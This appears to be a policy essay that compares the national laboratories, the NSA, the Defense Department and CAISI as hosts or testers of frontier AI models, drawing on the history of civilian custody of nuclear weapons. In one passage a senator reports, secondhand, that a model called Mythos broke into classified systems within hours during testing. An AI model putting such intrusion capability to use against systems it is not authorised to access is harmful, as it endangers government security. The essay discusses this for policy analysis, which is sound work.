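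A copy of Anthropic's models on a laboratory's own isolated computer would have kept running when the company suspended them in June. The laboratory knows which of its staff are foreign nationals, so it could have locked them out and let everyone else continue. Hosting would not have helped in February, when the president told agencies to stop using Claude, because a laboratory has to obey such an order even if it has the weights.

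No mix of suppliers can solve that problem, since a president who bars one company can bar another. The problem is especially serious if the laboratories are meant to serve as a check on developers. A president may be most likely to cut ties with a developer when the two are in open conflict, which is also when independent experts inside the government would most need to see what the developer's models can do. If the laboratories' access depends on the president's goodwill, they could lose it then.

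The dispute could also affect agreements with other developers. The Hill reported that during the ban, GSA proposed a contract clause that would let the government use an AI system "as necessary for any lawful Government purpose". If the department adopted a similar clause for hosted models, OpenAI might be unable to carry out its promised review of nuclear security uses at Los Alamos, and a developer that cared about such limits on use would have a good reason not to let the laboratories host its weights.

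## What does the history of civilian control of atomic weapons show?

The national laboratories grew out of an earlier attempt to keep a powerful technology in civilian hands. In 1946 Congress took the atomic bomb from the Army and gave it to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission had custody of every finished American weapon until 1951, of most of them until about 1958, and of none after 1967. Presidents transferred the weapons to the military in stages, using a power they already had under the 1946 law, and Congress never voted for the transfer.

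### The choice of 1945 and 1946

The War Department drafted the first plan for peacetime control, the May-Johnson bill, in 1945. It would have set up a part-time governing board with a full-time administrator and deputy, and serving military officers could have filled any of these posts. The Army could point to its success with the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb in about three years under General Leslie Groves.

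Most of the project's scientists opposed the May-Johnson bill, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Those at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange research freely now that the war was over, according to a site history from the Y-12 National Security Complex. Other opponents feared that officers would misuse the bomb, or thought that armed forces built on command and discipline would not be responsive enough to the public. Many called it a "military" bill, but the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that this was not entirely true. The bill allowed officers to run the program but did not require it.

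President Truman withdrew his support, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon proposed a substitute bill that put civilians in charge. Groves thought the bill was too weak on security and objected to civilians holding the weapons. Congress passed it anyway, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress acknowledged that nobody yet knew how civilian uses of atomic energy would change society. It still gave the new commission a near-monopoly. Five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager would develop, make and keep the country's atomic weapons. The commission took ownership of the bombs and nuclear material that the Manhattan Project had produced, and it took over the project's laboratories, including Los Alamos.

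The military kept some influence through a liaison committee, and an officer had to head the commission's division for military uses. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the whole program. The act also let the president "from time to time" direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, and that power was the legal basis for every later transfer.

### Truman's decision of 1948

The fullest official account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top secret report by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). It comes from the side that won, but it quotes both sides at length.

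At first there were few weapons to fight over. When the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed Truman in April 1947, the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team was ready to assemble one.

The military made its first serious bid for custody in 1948, as tension with the Soviet Union rose over Berlin. Its representatives defined custody as keeping count of the weapons, guarding, inspecting, and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. Both sides left the decision to use a bomb to the president.

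Speaking for the armed services, General Kenneth Nichols argued that the weapons had to be ready under a single command, and that the men who would use a bomb in battle needed experience handling and repairing it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain, and argued that skilled civilians learned how to improve the weapons by inspecting them. According to Wellerstein, Lilienthal's journals show that he had wider motives, since he thought the military far too eager to use the bomb and wanted to protect his young agency's independence.

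Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of atomic weapons on July 21, 1948. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities". He gave Forrestal several reasons, including public policy and the close link between custody and weapons research. But he also told Forrestal they might revisit the question after the fall election, which suggests his decision was partly political.

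### How the weapons changed hands

The commission's custody was already weaker than it looked. At one storage site in about 1950, it had 11 employees, while roughly 500 military personnel guarded, inspected and repaired the weapons. One commissioner came to consider civilian custody "an empty concept".

Early bombs held their nuclear material in a removable capsule, which made a gradual transfer to the military possible. In June 1950, Truman gave the military 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. After the Korean War began, he let the military store more sets in Britain, on Guam and on aircraft carriers. The capsules stayed with the commission in the United States, and aircraft would fly them out in a crisis.

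In April 1951, Truman approved the transfer of nine complete weapons to the Air Force, which moved them to Guam. Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, learned of the military's request indirectly and called the White House, but Truman had already decided. Dean considered this the "end of the Commission's civilian responsibility over a portion of our war reserve". The quotation comes from a commission paper that Sam Belk sent to President Kennedy's national security adviser in 1961 with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

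In September 1952, Truman approved a general rule giving the military custody of all atomic weapons abroad, and of as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The rule set no upper limit, and the military proposed the numbers.

President Eisenhower went much further. In June 1953 he let the military have capsules to match the non-nuclear parts it held, and in December 1954 he approved storing weapons at bases across the United States and overseas. In August 1955 he made an exception for bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which could go to military bases and ships only in the commission's custody.

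The commission therefore sent civilian custodians to live at bomber bases and on ships. This soon proved impractical, and in 1956 the commission began appointing military officers as its custodians instead. A ship's captain could then hold the bombs on the commission's behalf, so civilian custody became mostly a formality. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959 by transferring all dispersed weapons to the Defense Department.

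The table shows how the military's share grew. The figures up to 1959 are for the end of June and come from the Defense Department history. The 1961 figures come from Wellerstein, and the 1967 total comes from Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010).

| Date | Total weapons | Share in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0% |
| 1951 | 438 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,161 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,630 | 10% |
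| 1955 | 2,280 | 34% |
| 1957 | 5,828 | 39% |
| 1958 | 7,402 | 54% |
| 1959 | 12,305 | 68% |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | About 90% |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 100% |

Elsewhere, the same Defense Department office puts the military's share after the February 1959 transfer at about 82%. That higher figure may include weapons that Eisenhower had authorized for transfer but the commission had not yet delivered.

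The last step was administrative. By 1966 the commission was due to hold only 1,800 weapons, about 6% of the stockpile, and it stored them at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The two sides signed the final agreement in March 1967.

### Why civilian custody gave way

The military's strongest argument was speed. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, a president might have very little time to respond to an attack, and a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in transferring weapons. If a crew loaded a large bomb before the president authorized its transfer, they also had to unload it to insert the capsule. By the 1960s, nuclear missiles were ready in silos and submarines, and a civilian custodian could hardly store their warheads separately.

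In 1956 Eisenhower had tried to solve the problem by approving automatic transfer of the whole stockpile in an emergency. Under the agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense, a senior commander could trigger the transfer by confirming an attack on the United States, or the air defense commander could trigger it by issuing certain warnings. The commission would therefore lose custody of its remaining weapons in an emergency, when custody mattered most.

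The case for civilian expertise also weakened. By 1950 the military had about 1,500 people trained to look after the weapons, so Bradbury's claim that it could not do this no longer held. The commission, meanwhile, relied on the Defense Department for guards, storage space and even the communications network it used to reach its own custodians.

New designs eliminated the separate capsule and sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which made custody harder to divide. Wellerstein warns against giving this too much weight, arguing that designers could have built weapons to suit civilian custody if that had been the priority. Some of the technical obstacles therefore resulted from the government's choices.

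Later commissioners also fought less hard than Lilienthal had. The commission argued against transferring hydrogen bombs in 1955, but it wrote in its 1961 paper that any "concerted effort" for civilian control had ended in the spring of 1956. The commission could delay the military only as long as the president agreed with it.

Even so, the early years of custody may have been valuable. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to atomic strikes could have been disastrous, especially in response to Soviet actions in Europe or Chinese ones in Asia. That is impossible to prove, since Truman kept the decision to use the bomb. Civilian control did not prevent an arms race, as the commission itself built the 31,000 weapons. Lilienthal thought the military's demands for more bombs in 1949 were arbitrary, but he could not stop the buildup.

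Some civilian control remained after the loss of custody. The defense secretary is also a civilian, and only the president could authorize the use of a weapon, except in some cases that Eisenhower delegated in advance. But there was no longer a second civilian institution that physically held the weapons and had its own view of how dangerous they were.

### Promoter and regulator

The commission's next problem came from civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to license it. Critics argued that an agency eager to see reactors built would be too lenient about safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission's rules for reviewing the environmental effects of reactors did not meet the law's requirements.

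Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, nuclear weapons and the laboratories. The latter agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, so the department's laboratories descend from the side of the old commission that promoted atomic energy.

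The same conflict could arise with AI if the Hawley–Blumenthal bill required the department to evaluate the developers that supply its Genesis Mission. An official who needed OpenAI's credits to keep hundreds of research projects running might hesitate to report a serious fault in OpenAI's next model. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the evaluators their own budget and chain of command, but in 1974 it decided that separate agencies were necessary.

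### Secrets on library shelves

The laboratories did a poor job of keeping weapon designs secret, which is a different task from keeping the weapons safe from thieves. In May 1999, a House committee reported that China had obtained secret information on seven types of American nuclear warhead, according to the Arms Control Association. The Congressional Research Service's *DOE Security* notes that the CIA, the FBI and the department confirmed serious losses of classified information from the laboratories.

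President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) to investigate. Its panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, found that the department combined "science at its best" with the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. When the department was new, designs for the most advanced American weapons were found on publicly accessible library shelves at Los Alamos. The panel found that all the department's early security problems had lasted for twenty years, despite a major reorganization every two or three years. Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999) reported that the laboratories' computer networks were "riddled with vulnerabilities".

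The panel worked for only 90 days and promised anonymity to more than 100 witnesses. One defender of the department told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that he wanted to see the evidence behind the panel's claims. But the findings matched scores of earlier reports, and the confirmed losses are hard to dismiss.

Rudman's panel blamed a confused management structure and a scientific culture with little regard for security. It proposed moving the weapons work into a new agency, either semi-autonomous within the Energy Department or fully independent. Its members disagreed about which was better but agreed that the laboratories should never come under the Defense Department. They also wanted weapons scientists to keep in touch with other researchers on unclassified work, because they thought isolation would eventually harm both science and security.

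Congress chose the first option in the fall of 1999, and the NNSA opened in March 2000. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*, the plan was to give the agency considerable freedom to manage itself and to limit the energy secretary's oversight. During the agency's first months, two computer drives with nuclear secrets went missing at Los Alamos and later turned up. Rudman said the lapse was no surprise, because the department had done little to follow the panel's advice (Nextgov, *DOE ignored year-old security report*, 2000). A new agency could hardly have changed the laboratories' culture in that time, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the reform worked.

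### How far does the comparison hold?

While the Atomic Energy Commission held a warhead, the Air Force did not have it, so civilian custody restrained the military. If OpenAI gives a laboratory a copy of its model weights, however, OpenAI still has the original and can use it as before. A laboratory with the same model might help to balance the developer's power, but it would not reduce it.

Ownership is different too. In 1946, Congress could decide who would hold the bomb because the government had paid for it, built it and owned it. Private companies own today's frontier models, and several have comparable ones, whereas the United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946.

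Bradbury argued that the people who understood a weapon best should look after it, and in 1948 those people worked at his laboratory. The people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer, so his argument would now favor leaving the weights with the developer.

Model weights are more like warhead designs than warheads when it comes to theft. The owner of a stolen bomb can see that it is gone, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so its owner may not notice for years. The security record that Rudman's panel criticized is therefore the relevant one, but it is more than 25 years old and is of little use in judging an isolated network like Venado's. Anyone planning to store unreleased models at a laboratory would need a more recent security review.

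Engineers could imitate the removable capsule by encrypting the weights and giving half of the key to the laboratory and half to a second institution. This would work well for a copy in storage. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so scientists who wanted to use it every day would soon ask to keep the whole key, much as the Air Force asked to keep complete bombs.

The history is most useful for showing how civilian arrangements change under pressure. No single early transfer decided who would control the weapons, and most had a sensible justification. Venado's move from open science to classified work followed the same pattern on a small scale. A civilian laboratory with a valuable model would probably face requests from the military, and a president could grant them.

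A president could transfer AI models to the military more easily than bombs were transferred in the 1950s, because models can be copied. Each bomb transfer left the Atomic Energy Commission with one fewer, so its officials knew what they had lost. If a president ordered a laboratory to copy a model for the Defense Department, the laboratory would still have its own. For civilian custody of AI models to last, Congress would have to limit the president's power to order such transfers by law, for example by requiring public notice or a vote before any copy left the laboratory.

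## Are the laboratories better recipients than defense or intelligence agencies?

The best recipient depends on the job. The weapons laboratories are the best place to test a model for nuclear risks, and the NSA is the best place to test it for hacking. The laboratories have much less power than the NSA or the armed forces to turn a model against people. None of these institutions is independent of the president or has a general right to watch how a developer uses its own model.

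The table also includes CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, as a civilian alternative. The ratings are judgments, and some are based on little public evidence.

| Criterion | Laboratories | NSA | Rest of the Defense Department | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to coerce people | Low | High: surveillance and hacking | Highest: armed force | None of its own, but its department controls exports |
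| Technical skill | Best on nuclear risks; strong in science and computing | Best on hacking and codes | Best on military uses | Broadest experience of testing frontier models |
| Security of weights | Probably good on isolated networks, weaker elsewhere | Probably good, but insiders have stolen a lot | Uneven | Would need another body's secure computers |
| Openness | High at science laboratories, low at weapons laboratories | Very low | Low | Medium, and falling in 2026 |
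| Oversight by Congress and inspectors | Ordinary committees and a hard-to-block inspector | Special committees and a court, mostly in secret | Strong committees; the secretary can block an inspector | Ordinary committees and a hard-to-block inspector |
| Independence from the president | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Independence from developers | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The laboratories' advantages are spread across different sites. Argonne and Brookhaven are civilian and fairly open, but most of the cleared staff and isolated networks are at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest fall in between, with large science programs and some classified work. A model would have to go to one laboratory, so it would not get the full combination of civilian status, openness, cleared staff and secure networks.

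### Power over people

The NSA's job is to spy on foreigners, but it has also spied on Americans. For three decades, until 1975, telegraph companies gave the agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. In the late 1960s and early 1970s it kept a watch list that included Martin Luther King and two senators. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and a federal appeals court later ruled that Congress had not authorized the collection.

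Those programs were limited in practice because the agency gathered far more than its analysts could read. A frontier model could read nearly all of it. Defense One reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. He may be sincere, but people can't check millions of model judgments one by one.

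The director of the NSA also leads Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations. General Joshua Rudd listed both positions among the job's four roles in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), when he was the nominee to lead the NSA. The officer who decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to be a covered frontier model is therefore also in charge of people who would like to use the model.

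The rest of the Defense Department has soldiers and weapons. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the Army from enforcing the law at home, but the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions, largely at his or her own discretion.

A laboratory can't tap phones or send troops, and its guards protect only its own site. If the director of Argonne wanted to use a model against political opponents, the laboratory would have no surveillance data to feed it and no hackers or soldiers to act on its output. This is the best argument for the laboratories, because a model is most dangerous when its user already has the means to act on what it produces.

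But the laboratories are not completely separate from the defense and intelligence agencies. The Energy Department's intelligence office is part of the US intelligence community, and Sandia does work for the CIA and the FBI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the June order, ties the department more closely to these agencies. It requires the energy secretary to use the Genesis Mission to develop AI for national security missions. It also gave the secretary until October 3, 2026 to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" with the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA.

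It is unclear whether these exchanges exist yet or which models they cover. If they include frontier models, a model that a developer gave to Los Alamos could end up at the NSA unless the developer's contract prohibited it, and the laboratories' lack of coercive power would then matter very little.

CAISI tests models and writes standards, so it has no power over the public. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline in June.

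### Skill and computers

Some senators have argued for the Energy Department because of its skills. The 2024 proposal by Mitt Romney and three colleagues, recorded in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), cites the department's expertise in supercomputing and its long experience with classified information. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill that lapsed at the end of 2024, noted that the NNSA has both classified and unclassified computers.

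The usual objection is that companies supply much of the laboratories' computing power. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Argonne's new machines, and both do extensive business with AI developers. An evaluator that shares a machine with them might find it harder to criticize the industry. This matters less for Venado, which the government owns. Testing one model also takes only a small part of a large supercomputer.

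The laboratories have not shown publicly that they can match the NSA at hacking. Lawfare accepts that putting intelligence agencies in charge of testing "does make a lot of sense" because of their cybersecurity knowledge, but adds that CAISI had a head start in building the staff and tools to test models.

CAISI's strength is the breadth of its testing. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, developers give it versions of their models with fewer safeguards, so its testers can see what a model can do as well as what its safeguards normally allow. Its latest agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

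There is less evidence of how good CAISI's tests are. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, or the developers may have left them out. Even so, the British institute seems to be finding more flaws in American models than CAISI is, or at least getting more credit for finding them.

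### Who has kept secrets?

Every candidate has lost secrets. The NSA's losses are the most worrying for storing weights, because the stolen material resembled weights. Harold Martin, a contractor, took home up to 50 terabytes of government data over two decades before his arrest in 2016. That is roughly 50 times the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. In the same year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. North Korean hackers used one of them in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

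In 2022 and 2023, Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group. The Defense Department and its contractors employ millions of people, so the security of a model there would depend heavily on which part of the department held the weights.

The weapons laboratories' worst known security failures date from the 1990s. In 2020, Russian hackers got into business networks at the Energy Department, including the NNSA, and in July 2025 other hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach some of the department's systems. The department reported no loss of classified data in either case. The Russian operation also reached the Commerce Department, and in 2023 Chinese hackers read the commerce secretary's email.

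Counting these incidents is a poor way to rank the agencies, because the NSA is a bigger target than Argonne and probably better at noticing a theft. The cases suggest that isolated networks keep out most remote hackers but don't stop a trusted employee with a storage device. For unreleased weights, limiting how many people have access may matter more than which agency holds them.

Frontier models may also have made older security records less useful. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", according to the Associated Press. Warner attributed this to the head of the NSA, so the account is secondhand, and the testers may have started from inside the networks. But if the account is even partly accurate, a classified system would be a poor place to keep the weights of a model like Mythos until someone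 had fixed the weaknesses it found.

### Courts, committees and inspectors

Intelligence work has the most elaborate oversight, and Congress built most of it after learning about the telegrams and the watch list. The agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Since 1978 the government has needed an order from a special court for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The NSA has an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

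These bodies have caught abuses. In 2011, the court found that an NSA program was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and it ruled part of the program unconstitutional. But the court usually hears only the government's side. It had approved the program earlier without knowing it collected these messages, and it learned of them because the government disclosed how the program worked.

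The court also deals with surveillance and has no general authority over AI, so the NSA doesn't need its permission to receive an unreleased model or to use one to find security holes in a foreign network. Congress has started to address this in the 2026 defense act. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the intelligence agencies must have testing standards for models that they host in classified environments. But the section covers publicly available models, so it does little to regulate early access to unreleased ones.

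The laboratories answer to more congressional committees than defense or intelligence agencies do, including those for energy, science, armed services and spending. No court supervises their use of AI, but they don't do the kind of spying that the surveillance court was set up to supervise. The defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, as long as the secretary explains the reasons to Congress. The energy and commerce secretaries have no such power, which gives the laboratories' inspector general one advantage over the Pentagon's.

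In practice, the president can get around all these inspectors by dismissing them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law, which requires notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Laboratory staff may also find it easier to report abuses. Most of them work for contractors, and federal law protects contractors' employees who report abuses to Congress or an inspector general. That law excludes the intelligence agencies, whose staff can report separately to the intelligence committees through their inspectors general. Both groups would have to use secure channels to report the misuse of a secret model.

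The public can learn the least from the NSA, because a 1959 law lets it withhold almost anything about its activities. Los Alamos is also secretive, but it let a Vox reporter visit its Venado supercomputer and talk to the people who run it. Science laboratories publish most of their research.

CAISI used to be the most open about testing. According to Senator Budd's office, it published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026. Later that month the Commerce Department took down the page announcing its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports. The Washington Post, cited by Lawfare, explained that the department did so because the White House was sensitive about the subject. Reports emerged in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

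The new testing framework is no more open. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing sources, that it has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that an advanced model causes before its release. At the August meeting, the White House wouldn't let companies scan or photograph the text. A recipient in any agency might not be free to be open about early access, even if it wanted to be.

### Independence from the president

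The energy secretary serves the president, so a laboratory can't be much more independent than the NSA. The president can't simply dismiss the head of Argonne, because the laboratories' contractors employ their directors. But the Energy Department can put pressure on a contractor because it decides whether to renew the contract. In February, the department began reviewing its contracts with Anthropic as soon as the president ordered agencies to drop the company.

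The leaders of the NSA and CAISI have even less protection. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh as head of the NSA in April 2025. A year later, the administration pushed out CAISI's new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. CAISI still had no permanent leader in August.

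An agency's civilian status affects what a president could do with the model, but doesn't make the agency independent. A president who took over CAISI could suppress a report or favor one developer, while one who misused the NSA could also read people's messages.

### Independence from developers

The laboratories already rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, companies they would be judging. These companies have also pledged $500 million in tools and credits to the Genesis consortium. At the 2025 jam, developers could keep a model's name out of publications about its failures.

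The Pentagon has close ties to developers too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information, and the companies are expected to help shape how the armed forces use their products. Still, the Pentagon showed in February it was willing to fall out with a supplier. It may be more likely to clash with a developer over limits on military use than over safety.

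CAISI does not buy models on that scale, but it can only test what developers agree to show it, and a developer it embarrassed could withdraw. The NSA also depends on developers' goodwill under the June order, although they may be more afraid of offending the NSA.

### What wide scientific use adds

Supporters of the laboratories can also argue that more people would benefit from a model hosted there. An unreleased model at the NSA would serve a few secret missions, while the same model at the science laboratories could help with research on fusion, medicine and materials. Having many users across different fields would also make it harder for one official to keep the model's abilities to themselves.

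Early access conflicts with wide use. If a model is too dangerous to release, giving it to thousands of scientists, many of them visitors or foreign nationals, would defeat the purpose of holding it back. Limiting it to a few hundred cleared staff would be safer but would benefit science much less.

Scientists who use a model are not monitoring its developer. A chemist might notice that a new version is far better at planning a synthesis, but she wouldn't learn that an executive had spent the previous month asking another copy how to influence an election. Auditors would have to find that out, and any agency could hire them.

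### The case for defense and intelligence agencies

People who favor defense or intelligence agencies mostly argue from urgency. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and defense, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). If a foreign rival will have a similar model within months, every week of warning helps, while the laboratories' fusion research can usually wait.

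Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, and events in April 2026 suggest why one agency isn't enough. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview by then, but CISA, which protects civilian government networks, did not. Giving a model to the government's best hackers doesn't automatically help the people who have to repair hospitals' and water companies' software. The NSA also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because it can use them against foreign targets.

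In the spring, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office also proposed a large evaluation center under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

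Commerce had an interest in protecting its own role. The first prediction looks doubtful so far, since more than ten companies went to the August meeting about a framework in which the NSA has a leading role. The second is more plausible. A foreign government may accept a standards body's finding that an American model is safe, but it has good reason to doubt the same finding from an agency that spies on it.

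ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, advises Congress not to put a testing institute in the Defense Department or the intelligence community because of the legal rules on "US persons". It names the Energy Department as one possible home. The rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, including American companies. If a developer has offered its model for testing, its consent probably solves most of the problem. The rules would matter more if an agency had to investigate a developer that wasn't cooperating.

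Civil liberties groups worry about the users rather than the developers. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the June memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum rules out unlawful surveillance, but it also tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that national security staff depend on.

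A commander has a fair reason to want a model that its developer can't withdraw, because nobody should lose a tool in the middle of a battle. But this also removes a check on misuse. In February Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A developer that had handed over its weights under the new terms could refuse to sign the next contract, but it couldn't stop the military from misusing the model it already had. The memorandum covers any agency with a national security role, so the same terms could apply at the weapons laboratories, though the model there would be further from the people who carry out surveillance.

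### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Suppose a developer has spent five months internally using a new model that is far better than any public model at hacking, biology and physics. The developer offers the government 30 days of access before giving the model to trusted partners. Government staff log in to the developer's servers and use a version with fewer safeguards.

| Recipient | What it could do in 30 days | What it might find | Whom it would tell |
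|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories and NNSA | Ask unclassified questions about nuclear weapons; secret ones only if the model is on a classified network | Whether the model gives real help toward a bomb | The developer, in general terms; the energy secretary, in secret |
| Science laboratories | Try hard research problems | Large advances and serious errors | The department and the developer; the public, if the terms allow |
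| NSA | Run hacking tests; look for weaknesses in important software | Whether the model qualifies as covered; flaws that attackers could use | Other agencies and the intelligence committees; sometimes the software's makers |
| Rest of the Defense Department | Try planning, logistics and weapons tasks | Military uses and failures | Its own leaders and the armed services committees |
| CAISI | Repeat its tests for hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomy | Changes since earlier models; ways around the safeguards | The developer and the White House; the public, if officials allow it |

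Much of this would depend on how the model is delivered. Testers can't enter nuclear secrets on a developer's servers, so the NNSA's best test requires a copy of the model in a classified setting. Los Alamos's o3 was announced as in service between 89 and 119 days after it arrived in briefcases. At that pace, the 30 days would end long before testers could ask a classified question.

An earlier government plan, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), directed the Energy Department to prepare secure computers, automated tests, and legal and technical tools for moving developers' models onto those computers quickly. The NNSA then had to finish a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. That deadline is realistic if the computers are ready and approved before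 the model arrives, but not if officials start negotiating on the first day.

The memorandum gave agencies another 30 days to share their results with CAISI's predecessor. Under the June order's timetable, trusted partners might have been using the model for a month by then. Any new version of the plan would need a deadline for warnings that falls within the access period.

The NSA could learn useful things much sooner, since its hackers can test a model on ordinary software without revealing secrets, but it would have trouble handling the results. If the model found 3,000 possible weaknesses and staff could check 20 a day, 2,400 would remain unchecked after 30 days. The government has a process for deciding which weaknesses to disclose and which to keep for spying. The NSA runs its secretariat, and the Energy and Commerce Departments have seats, but the process was not designed to handle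 thousands of cases a month.

The science laboratories would probably have the least to report about danger after a month with the model. Their scientists would find out whether it can solve problems that earlier models couldn't, which would be useful to a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing. But the government would learn much less about a specific threat from a physicist's good experience with the model than from a failed safety test.

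No recipient would learn how the company's leaders had used the model in the five months before the offer, because that information is in the developer's records and the June order provides only for access to models.

After 30 days the government has little formal power. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, concludes that a developer could apparently release the model despite the government's concerns, though it might face legal or financial retaliation. It also suggests that the government might restrict a model before its own testing period ended, as it did to Anthropic's models in June. So a laboratory that found a serious danger on the 29th day could only try to persuade the developer or ask another part of the government to step in.

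The recipient might also want to keep the model. If the NSA found it very useful and the developer postponed its release, the agency and the company could end up being the only ones that had it. That would conflict with the policy's aim of stopping a few people from holding that advantage alone.

### Should different agencies do the four jobs?

The case for dividing the work is strong, because no agency is good at every part of it. Science laboratories could use models for research. The NNSA could test for nuclear risks, the NSA could test for hacking risks, and CAISI could test for other risks and deal with developers. A separate body could monitor how developers use their own models. Few models would need a custodian, since most testers can work through a developer's servers.

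Biden's memorandum divided testing in a similar way. CAISI's predecessor was to lead unclassified tests, except those for nuclear risks, and serve as the main contact for companies. The NSA was to run classified tests for hacking risks, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear risks. The department was also to set up a pilot project for classified tests of chemical and biological risks.

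NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum in June 2026. Its public text doesn't require the Energy Department to test models for nuclear risks, though a classified annex might. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, has since asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together. The division may partly survive in practice, but a new president can issue a memorandum to end anything a predecessor set up by memorandum.

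Several bodies could receive a model on the same day, so that none had it alone. If the NSA reported that a model was harmless and the NNSA disagreed, someone would have to explain the difference. The body with the most to hide would also know that the others could repeat its tests.

Joint access works best if everyone logs in to the developer's servers. If each agency holds the weights, the risk of theft grows with every copy. If four holders each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 8%. The exchanges under NSPM-11 would be a poor form of joint access, because all four participants serve the president and do national security work. Neither CAISI nor anyone from Congress is among them.

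The 2024 Senate proposal included a committee modeled on the one that reviews foreign takeovers of American companies, with experts on loan from several departments. A committee like this would make it harder for one agency to hide a result, although every member would still answer to the same president. It might also be slow. The takeover committee gets 45 days for a first review, 1.5 times as long as the June order allows for access.

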